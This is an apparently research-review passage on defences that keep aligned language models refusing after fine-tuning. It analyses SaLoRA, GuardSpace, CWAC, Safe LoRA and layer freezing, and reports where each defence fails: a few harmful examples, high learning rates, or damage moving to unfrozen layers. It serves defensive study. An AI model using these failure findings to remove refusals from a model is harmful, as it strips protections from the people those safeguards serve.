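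They conclude that the refusal mechanism fails because the features that trigger it have changed. The probes show that the features moved, but not that the information in them disappeared. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model might separate the two classes just as well, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. The experiment also does not show that the movement caused the harmful responses, since the same training could have caused both.

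### Why harmless data affect safety weights

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why harmless data should disturb the weights behind refusal. Let W_S be the part of a layer's weights that responds most strongly to harmful prompts, X the layer's inputs on harmless training data, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight update is GXᵀ. If harmless prompts also activate W_S, so that ‖W_S X‖ is greater than some positive number γ, then

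‖W_S (GXᵀ)ᵀ‖ = ‖W_S XGᵀ‖ ≥ σ_min(G) × ‖W_S X‖ > γ × σ_min(G)

where σ_min(G) is the smallest singular value of G. The left side measures how far the update acts on the same inputs as the safety weights. If it is above zero, training on harmless data changes how the layer treats those inputs.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that harmless prompts activate the safety weights, for which Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments. The lower bound can also be uninformative, because the relevant singular value is zero or close to it if a batch has more tokens than the layer has outputs, or if one token has almost no gradient. The proposition therefore describes how damage could arise but does not predict how much.

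### How SaLoRA restricts the adapter

SaLoRA adds a fixed matrix C to each adapted layer, in four steps:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the aligned model, and record each layer's outputs, WX_h.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these outputs are strongest. The top few become the columns of U, and their number is the safety rank.
3. Compute C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and place it after the adapter. The adapter's contribution to the layer changes from BAx to CBAx. Training updates A and B but not C.
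4. After training, multiply C into B, so that the provider does not have to store C. The saved adapter is still twice the usual size because it includes the starting values of A and B.

Ideally, C would minimise the overlap between what the trained adapter adds on harmful prompts and the layer's original output on them. Nobody knows the trained values of A and B in advance, so Li and colleagues instead minimise ‖CᵀWX_h‖, which limits the overlap for an adapter output of any given size. Setting C to zero would remove the overlap but also disable the adapter, so they let C remove only a fixed number of directions. Singular value decomposition identifies the best directions to remove.

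Suppose a layer has two outputs and the safety direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Then C has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). If the adapter would add (5, 0), C changes this to (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to u. If the layer originally produced (6, 8) on a harmful prompt, it now produces (9.2, 5.6), and the projection onto u is still 10. Without C, the output would have been (11, 8) and the projection would have risen to 13.

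However, the output on this harmful prompt still moves by four units, and later layers can turn that movement into a change in the refusal signal, as they can with RefusalGuard's edits. Li and colleagues also choose U without comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The strongest directions on harmful prompts may therefore be ones the model uses for all English text, in which case C would also block changes that the customer's task needs.

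### Why SaLoRA needs its own starting point

With the usual LoRA starting values, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues suspect that C interferes with the gradients and makes it harder for training to converge.

Their remedy starts the adapter from parts of the original weights that matter for the customer's task. They find the strongest directions, U_t, in the layer's outputs on the customer's training examples. They also split the weight matrix W into its main components and keep the r largest, written U_r S_r V_rᵀ. The starting values are

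B = U_t U_tᵀ U_r √S_r and A = √S_r V_rᵀ

BA contains the largest components of W, limited to output directions that the task uses. Because BA no longer starts at zero, SaLoRA subtracts CBA from the frozen weights, so the model begins training with exactly the aligned model's behaviour.

### Results for SaLoRA

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca for one epoch with rank-16 adapters. They used 70% of AdvBench to compute C and the other 30% as test prompts. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

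| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

Mistral was safer after fine-tuning with SaLoRA than before. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened its other features and left the protected ones relatively stronger. Adding the Self-Reminder prompt lowered Mistral's rate of harmful responses further, to 15.7%. SaLoRA also kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about as safe as the original model against harmful requests with automatically optimised endings.

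The safety rank was 32 in all of these experiments. A higher rank would protect more of the features but leave the adapter fewer directions for the task. Most layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat have 4,096 outputs, so a rank of 32 blocks less than 1% of the output directions. Li and colleagues say their method needs no extra settings, but a provider would still have to choose the rank.

SaLoRA seemed to improve accuracy on the commonsense questions as well as safety. The next table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy over eight tests and its share of harmful responses. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that, like SaLoRA, starts from the largest components of the weights, but it has no safety module.

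| Adapter rank | LoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2% / 7.8% | 61.2% / 5.8% | 62.9% / 0.0% |
| 32 | 60.5% / 5.8% | 61.9% / 9.4% | 62.3% / 1.4% |
| 64 | 62.8% / 8.5% | 65.9% / 10.1% | 65.7% / 0.7% |

PiSSA's similar accuracy suggests that SaLoRA's gain over LoRA comes from the starting values and not from C. At rank 32, the entire gain comes from one test, HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 47.6% and LoRA scored 31.1%.

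All the training data in these experiments were harmless, and the prompts used to compute C came from the same collection as the test prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* describes an attempt to reproduce SaLoRA in a different set-up, where 10% of the training data were harmful by default. The paper leaves out SaLoRA's results because they were consistently worse than those of every other defence in the comparison. Without the figures, readers can't tell how badly SaLoRA did, but there is no good evidence that it withstands harmful fine-tuning.

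### GuardSpace: blocking harmful inputs to the adapter

That paper introduced GuardSpace, and appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. GuardSpace uses each layer's inputs instead of its outputs. The provider runs harmful prompts through the aligned model, collects a layer's inputs as the columns of X, and computes K = XXᵀ. K records which input directions harmful prompts use and how strongly.

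To split the layer's weights, GuardSpace applies singular value decomposition to WK, which ranks the components of W by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. It then multiplies by the inverse of K to recover the weights. The 128 weakest components become the adapter's starting values, and the rest stay frozen. When the researchers deleted up to 1,024 of the weakest components without any training, the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%, so the model can refuse without them.

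The other part of GuardSpace is a projection onto the null space of K, which is the set of input directions that the sampled harmful prompts do not use at all. If the columns of Q are the eigenvectors of K with an eigenvalue of zero, then P = QQᵀ, and the layer computes

W′x + BAPx, with W′ = W − B₀A₀P

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values.

Suppose a layer's input has two components, and the inputs from the sampled harmful prompts are nonzero only in the first. Then P = diag(0, 1). P maps a harmful input of (2, 0) to (0, 0), so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output, whatever the values of A and B. It maps an input of (2, 3) from a mathematics problem to (0, 3), which the adapter can still respond to.

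This restricts the adapter more than SaLoRA does, because the layer's whole output stays the same on the sampled prompts. The next layer then receives the same input as before, so its adapter adds nothing either, and so on through the network. The model's response to a sampled prompt must therefore start with the same token as before. Later tokens can still change, because the projection comes from prompts alone. Like Safety Anchor, the method relies on the rest of a refusal following from its opening.

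In practice, the guarantee is probably approximate. The main experiments used 520 prompts, which probably contain more tokens than a typical layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat has inputs (4,096). Few or no eigenvalues would then be exactly zero, so the provider would have to treat very small ones as zero too.

### Results for GuardSpace

The table shows results after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score from the BeaverTails moderation model, then task accuracy.

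| Model and task | Aligned model | LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 4.4 / 26.3% | 48.0 / 94.5% | 1.2 / 95.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 4.4 / 66.3% | 17.6 / 84.3% | 2.4 / 85.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 4.4 / 13.0% | 56.0 / 23.8% | 3.6 / 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8 / 49.0% | 30.0 / 66.4% | 3.2 / 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 2.0 / 77.2% | 50.0 / 69.8% | 2.8 / 70.2% |
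| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10.4 / 31.6% | 60.0 / 40.6% | 12.4 / 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 9.6 / 57.4% | 74.0 / 66.4% | 12.0 / 73.8% |

GuardSpace kept every model about as safe as it was originally. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on GSM8K with zero to 20% harmful data, its harmful score never rose above 3.6 with GuardSpace but reached 60.0 with LoRA. After training on film reviews, Llama 2 scored 45.8% on MMLU with GuardSpace and 42.5% with LoRA, down from 46.1% before fine-tuning.

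The accuracy comparison somewhat favours GuardSpace because its adapter has rank 128 and the LoRA baseline has rank 8, which gives GuardSpace 16 times as many trainable parameters in each matrix it adapts. The LoRA scores for Llama 2 are also identical to those in *AsFT*, which suggests they were copied rather than measured again.

Nearly all the protection comes from the projection. On GSM8K, Llama 2's harmful score was 5.2 with the projection alone, 52.0 with the special starting values alone and 3.6 with both. On AG News, the score with the starting values alone was 58.8, far worse than ordinary LoRA's 17.6. Freezing the weight components that respond most to harmful prompts therefore does little to preserve refusals if the adapter can still change the layer's output on those prompts.

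In one control experiment, a random projection replaced P, and ASR on HEx-PHI was close to 100% from the first epoch. With no projection, ASR stayed low for several epochs before rising above 20%. The paper treats this as proof that the null space matters, but the result is puzzling because a random projection only restricts the adapter, which should not make a model much less safe than having no restriction. Some other difference between the runs may have caused the result.

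The paper does not measure over-refusal with a standard test. It presents sensible answers to three borderline questions as evidence that GuardSpace remains helpful, but elsewhere it counts a refusal to suggest pranks at Walmart as a success.

### CWAC: constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a defence must constrain both weights and activations. Their method is called Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC). Consider a layer with weights W₀ and input h₀. If training changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the change in Wh, before any nonlinear step, is approximately

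W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

When fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input activations by Δh, the layer's output changes by approximately W₀Δh + ΔWh₀. Constraining only the weights leaves the first term free, and constraining only the activations leaves the second free. For example, if W₀ = 3, h₀ = 2, ΔW = 0.5 and Δh = 1, the two terms are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The true change is 4.5, since the approximation leaves out the product ΔWΔh, which is 0.5.

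The argument against constraining only the weights applies better to defences that cover some weight matrices than to those that cover all of them. For a fixed prompt, the input to a layer changes only if training has changed an earlier layer, so constraining every matrix would also limit Δh, although small changes could still accumulate. The argument against constraining only activations is stronger, because holding them steady on a few reference prompts does not determine what happens on others. But CWAC also computes its weight constraint from reference prompts, so combining the two constraints does not remove this problem.

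For the weights, CWAC uses almost the same projection as GuardSpace, but applies it during full fine-tuning instead of to an adapter. The projection restricts weight updates to the input directions in which K has eigenvalues below a small threshold. It covers only the matrix that produces the output of each feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a layer, in the intermediate layers. Peng and colleagues describe projecting the gradient in one part of the paper and the weight update in another. The two can give different results because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each entry separately, so an update can leave the permitted directions if the projection comes before the rescaling.

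For the activations, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Its training data are about 100 million tokens, 70% from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses and 30% from web text. They select the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and penalise changes in them on harmful prompts:

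L = L_user + λ × the average of ‖z − z_aligned‖²

where z contains the values of the selected features and λ is 0.5. The rest of the model's activations can change freely.

Peng and colleagues tested each constraint separately after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. The table gives the harmful score averaged over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K.

| Model | Ordinary | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
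|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 64.8 | 19.3 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Each constraint prevented at least half of the harm on its own. Adding the activation penalty to the weight constraint made three of the models safer, but Mistral was safer with the weight constraint alone. These results support using both in most cases, but they don't show that either is insufficient alone.

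The accuracy results are harder to trust. Average accuracy was four to five points higher with both constraints than with only the weight constraint, although an extra penalty normally makes a task harder to learn. Peng and colleagues also report that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored about 70% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas in 2024 Qi and colleagues reported 41.7% and Lyu and colleagues 33.4%.

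CWAC also protects less when training is harsher. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on film reviews with CWAC, its harmful score rose from 10.5 with 5% harmful data to 30.8 with 50%, compared with 72.7 and 82.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁴, the score reached 68, against 80 for ordinary fine-tuning. The learning rate should matter much less if training could not change the model's outputs on harmful prompts. Training probably still changes them through the attention weights and other matrices that CWAC leaves free.

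### Data, cost and coverage

None of the three methods requires the base model or knowledge of which customer examples are harmful. They differ more in the preparation they involve than in training time.

| | SaLoRA | GuardSpace | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data needed | About 300 prompts with safe responses | 520 prompts for each part | Prompts for both constraints, and about 70 million tokens for the autoencoder |
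| Preparation | 7 minutes | 17 to 24 minutes | 18 minutes, plus 6.5 hours for the autoencoder |
| Extra training time | 1% | None reported | 5% to 10% |
| Reusable for new customers | C only, since the starting values depend on the customer's data | Yes | Yes |

GuardSpace uses up to 58 GB of memory to prepare a 7-billion-parameter model, but this preparation is done only once per model. SaLoRA and GuardSpace are therefore practical for most providers. CWAC's autoencoder requires more resources, and Peng and colleagues warn that the protection depends on the autoencoder's quality.

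All three methods depend on how well the harmful prompts represent later requests. In the example with P = diag(0, 1), a new harmful request might produce the input (2, 1). The projection reduces this to (0, 1), so whatever the adapter has learned about that direction affects the response. More varied prompts would cover more directions but leave fewer for the customer's task.

GuardSpace has the best evidence on how well a projection built from a limited set of prompts covers other harmful prompts. With 120 prompts, Llama 2's harmful score after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 24.8. With 220 it was 4.4, and adding more made little difference. The researchers also built a projection from hateful prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested the model on similar prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.6, the same as for the aligned model, compared with 34.4 for LoRA.

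The disability prompts cover a new topic, but they come from the same dataset as the others and have a similar form. Zong and colleagues found that refusals transfer much better to new topics than to new formats, so harmful requests in the customer's own format would be a harder test. A harmful request disguised as a mathematics problem, as in GSM-Danger, probably produces many of the same activations as a real mathematics problem. An adapter trained on mathematics has to respond to those activations, so a projection that blocked them would also keep it from doing the task. Peng and colleagues themselves cite evidence that safety-related representations are not linearly distinct from others, which would make this conflict common.

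## Does safety sit in a separate part of the network?

Restricting an adapter works best if the new task can be learned without changing the directions that refusals depend on. SaLoRA (by Li and colleagues) and GuardSpace estimate those directions from activations, while Safe LoRA and AsFT estimate them from the weight difference V. All these methods rely on an assumption that has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that some directions matter more for refusals than others, and the strong form is that those directions matter for nothing else, so blocking changes to them would preserve refusals without hurting performance on the task.

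The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. Suppose training can move a model a distance a along one direction and b along another, which lowers its refusal score by 3a + b and raises its task score by 2a + 3b. The first direction matters three times as much for refusals as the second, so the weak form is true, but both directions also matter for the task, so the strong form is false.

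An ordinary training step that moves 2 along the first direction and 3 along the second raises the task score by 13 and lowers the refusal score by 9. If a defence blocks the first direction, training has to move 4.3 along the second to gain the same 13 points, which lowers the refusal score by only 4.3. The defence about halves the damage even though the strong form is false. But an attacker can still lower the refusal score by 9 by moving 9 along the second direction.

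### Do the strongest alignment directions contain safety?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) require a safety subspace to contain most of any update that affects safety and to barely overlap with updates for unrelated tasks. They tested the strongest directions in V as candidates, using two Llama and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Because V also contains general instruction-following, they repeated the tests with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses.

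They fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each finished update that lay inside the candidate subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of both kinds of update, and no more than a random subspace of the same size. But the part inside it generally improved mathematics or increased harm more than the part inside a random subspace. Any change in these directions therefore seems to have a large effect.

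Next, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The table shows the results of keeping only half of the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the average harm score on AdvBench, which GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5.

| Model | Aligned | Whole update | Strongest half of V | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 60% / 2.16 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 |
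| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 73% / 1.99 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 1.96 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 |

V's strongest directions do not appear to be the safe ones. In all three models, keeping them gave slightly less mathematical accuracy for each unit of added harm than keeping a random half. Removing them did not help either, since accuracy fell faster than with random removal and harm fell at about the same rate.

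V can still help, however. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a comparison missing from the original Safe LoRA experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, then either projected every update in the style of Safe LoRA or shrank it to the same size without changing its direction. The model refused 88% to 96% of AdvBench requests after projection and 48% to 78% after plain shrinking, so the directions mattered. But the projection left at most 17% of an update's size, and much of its benefit came from shrinking alone. When an attacker had trained the update to spread evenly across the adapter's directions, the two methods worked equally well.

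### Do safe and harmful updates overlap?

Safety might still occupy some other subspace that V does not reveal. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if one contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Random subspaces also overlap somewhat, by an average of 0.1 for two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space.

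Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap heavily. Ponkshe and colleagues found that all pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. This could partly reflect a shared training procedure, since the researchers made both of those updates themselves, whereas the models' developers did the alignment. That explanation works less well for the models the researchers safety-tuned themselves, where the safety update overlapped most with the mathematical one.

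Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in either weights or activations, and that projection is unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of ability.

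The conclusion about activations is too strong. Their measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, but two groups of activations can share those directions and still be separate. The refusal direction could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts even if it accounts for little of the total variation. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on six aligned models and applied them unchanged to the same models after harmful fine-tuning. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 75% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

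This separation largely predates alignment, as does the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues also found in base models. Newly trained probes scored 91% to 94% on three base models and 95% to 98% on their aligned versions. A model can therefore have a distinct signal for harmful requests without a separate mechanism for refusing them.

### Does freezing safety-critical weights preserve refusals?

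If refusals depended only on certain weights, a provider could freeze those weights and train the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected weights that ranked high for safety but not for general ability.

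Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing the top safety weights without first excluding those important for general ability lowered accuracy to about 35%. Some weights therefore matter mainly for refusals, but many of the weights most important for refusals also support other abilities.

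Freezing the top safety weights did little to protect the model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 AdvBench requests after fine-tuning on a few Alpaca examples. Any response without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

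Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates pathways around the original safety mechanism. Their pruning result is consistent with this, because removing a part can break a mechanism even if protecting that part is not enough to keep the mechanism working.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, had more success with the same model and dataset by freezing whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights. Only 1.3% of these units served safety alone, while about 70% served both safety and general ability. Freezing the safety-only units and the most important shared ones, about 7.5% of the total, lowered the rate of maximally harmful responses after training on Alpaca from 16.1% to 7.2%. Freezing all the shared units lowered it to 4.5%. The reductions were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 23.0% to 19.4% and 18.7% respectively, even though Li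 and Kim also froze its first 12 layers. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as many epochs so that these models fitted the training data at least as well as the unfrozen ones.

Differences in how much fine-tuning damaged safety probably explain much of the disagreement. In Li and Kim's experiment, fine-tuning on Alpaca without freezing raised the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench to only 5.3%, compared with 94% in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Both experiments measured ASR by checking responses for refusal phrases. Freezing can slow mild damage but still fail once training has moved the unfrozen weights far enough.

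### What happens when the safety layers are frozen?

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few consecutive middle layers that are crucial for telling harmful requests from normal ones. Its defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes those layers and trains the others. SPPFT largely preserved refusals in tests with ordinary instructions and backdoor data.

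Lee and colleagues asked whether this protection would survive training on plainly harmful examples. To find the layers involved, they first ran an aligned model and its damaged copy on the same text, replacing one layer's hidden state in the damaged copy with the aligned model's at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, refusals returned abruptly when they made this replacement at layer 15.

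They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The model refused at most 1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack. Copying the aligned model's hidden state now restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to the layers that could still change. Refusals also stayed near zero in five other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the damage again appeared above the frozen layers.

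The first measurement showed that after one particular attack, the upper layers could still produce a refusal from a healthy middle-layer state. It could not show what those layers would learn if the attack had to go through them. Lu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they constrained only an inner layer.

In four models for which SPPFT's developers had published the layers to freeze, freezing those layers left refusal rates between 0% and 19% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere gave similar refusal rates.

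Counting refusals somewhat understates the benefit of freezing. Llama Guard 3 rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's responses unsafe after the unrestricted attack, but 23% to 63% when the lower layers were frozen. Many of the other responses warned that the request was illegal or unethical without using a refusal phrase. Freezing the same number of upper layers gave almost none of this benefit, so the position of the frozen layers matters.

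Position matters most when there is little harmful data. The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused AdvBench requests after training on 100 examples, some of them harmful. The ranges cover three runs.

| Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Top 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

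The model with layers 0 to 17 frozen still learned the harmless task, though slightly less well than the unrestricted one in most runs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend freezing only as a defence against accidental contamination. It may fail even at that with larger datasets, since 5% of 5,000 examples would be 250 harmful ones, far more than it took to overcome the defence here.

### Adding safety without losing ability

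The best evidence for a separate safety subspace comes from work on adding refusals rather than preserving them. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained aligned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses and no ordinary data. Each cell in the table gives the figure before training, after full fine-tuning and after training with a LoRA adapter. WildJailbreak is a test set of jailbreaks, and MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems.

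| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% / 0.1% / 7.8% | 70.4 / 67.2 / 69.5 | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% / 0.1% / 0.5% | 54.5 / 9.3 / 53.5 | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56.7% / 0.0% / 7.2% | 56.8 / 6.3 / 53.4 | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6 |

The adapter made all three models much safer with little loss of ability, except for a drop of about three points on MMLU for Mistral. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the weight updates. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The largest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

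A value below 0.1 is weak evidence that safety is separate. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, and the largest of many such values will be several times higher. The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of directions in each original matrix. Adapters trained on finance and code provide stronger evidence, because they overlapped more with the original directions and reduced general performance more. Refusals may therefore depend less on the model's main directions than those tasks do.

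*Safety at One Shot* (2026) also reports that safety gradients lie in only a few directions, and that a single refusal example gives nearly the same update direction as a whole batch. This helps explain why a small adapter or a few safety examples can restore refusals.

But refusals that are easy to add are not necessarily easy to preserve. In the example at the start of this section, moving by (−3, 2) raises the refusal score by 7 and leaves the task score unchanged, even though the strong form is false. Blocking that direction would not protect refusals, because the ordinary training step (2, 3) is at right angles to it and still lowers the refusal score by 9.

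### Why a defence can work without the strong form

The evidence supports the weak form of the assumption and counts heavily against the strong one. This damages adapter defences less than Ponkshe and colleagues suggest, partly because their projections removed parts of an update after training had finished. SaLoRA and GuardSpace restrict the adapter throughout training, so it can learn a harmless task in the directions that remain. The same flexibility lets harmful training get around frozen layers.

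Fine-tuning on harmless data rewards only task performance, so a defence that blocks the update directions most damaging to refusals can preserve most of them with little loss on the task. Harmful examples also reward compliance with harmful requests, so training on them will push the model towards compliance along any directions left unblocked.

GuardSpace withstood 20% harmful data probably because it restricts every adapted layer, so the damage cannot move to a later one. But a task such as answering toxicologists' questions about poisons would probably need many of the directions that GuardSpace blocks. Safety and the task would then not be fully separate, and fine-tuning would reduce either accuracy or safety.

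## How do the defences compare when they are measured in the same way?

Published results for the same defence, model and training data can differ sharply. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, Hsu and colleagues found that Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%, a relative reduction of 92%. In the SaLoRA experiments, Safe LoRA lowered the share of harmful responses from 23.7% to 15.7%, a relative reduction of 34%.

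In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) use the SaLoRA paper and the study by Hsu and colleagues to show why readers can't rank scores from different studies. Hsu and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer, trained for five epochs and searched the responses for refusal phrases. The SaLoRA experiments used rank-16 adapters, one epoch and the classifier Llama Guard 3. The learning rates and test prompts also differed.

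*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) adds that researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, because training is expensive. As a result, even the effects of basic settings are unclear. For example, Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues found that harm generally grew with more epochs.

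### An uneven test of safety examples

A comparison within one study can also be uneven. Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with ordinary safety examples and with safety examples that carry a secret prompt. They used ten safety examples, 10% of the number of harmful examples, and kept the same ten for every dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model and data | Ordinary LoRA | Ten safety examples | Ten with a secret prompt | Safe LoRA |
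|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 3.6% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 20.6% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 50,000 Alpaca examples | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 6.7% |

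Adding ten safety examples gave a lower ASR than Safe LoRA in three of the first four rows. Safe LoRA looks far better only on Alpaca, where ten examples are 0.02% of the data. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples for 20,000 Alpaca instructions, or 2.5% to 5%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods need enough examples to work, so the Alpaca result is weak evidence against those methods.

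Which defence performs best can also depend on the learning rate. Yang and colleagues found that safety examples and the secret prompt kept harmful scores low only within a narrow range of learning rates, while AsFT worked over a wider range. Other comparisons leave out whole families of methods. For example, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that they compared CSULoRA only with other LoRA methods, not with refusal training.

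### Choosing the settings by task accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety researchers should choose training settings by how well the model does the task, as customers normally do. They fine-tuned the aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, the science-question sets ARC and Science10k, and BoolQ, whose answers are true or false. For each model and dataset, they tried adapters of rank 16 and 64, on either two attention matrices or all the linear ones, and tested the model after each of five epochs.

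The 1,840 harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, SORRY-Bench and the unsafe part of XSTest. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful. For the Alpaca models, a second classifier, released with SORRY-Bench, judged whether each response complied with the request.

Harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while task accuracy was usually highest at the end. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with a harm rate of 27%, was safer. Only the smallest model became less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. A study that stops after one epoch could therefore report damage that is no longer present when a customer trains for the best accuracy.

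The answers in ARC and BoolQ are a single letter or word, and some models trained on them learned to respond to everything that way, including harmful requests. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these responses unsafe, even though a response of "C" doesn't help with a harmful request. The measured harm rate after training on ARC was 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and 35.8% for Qwen3-8B.

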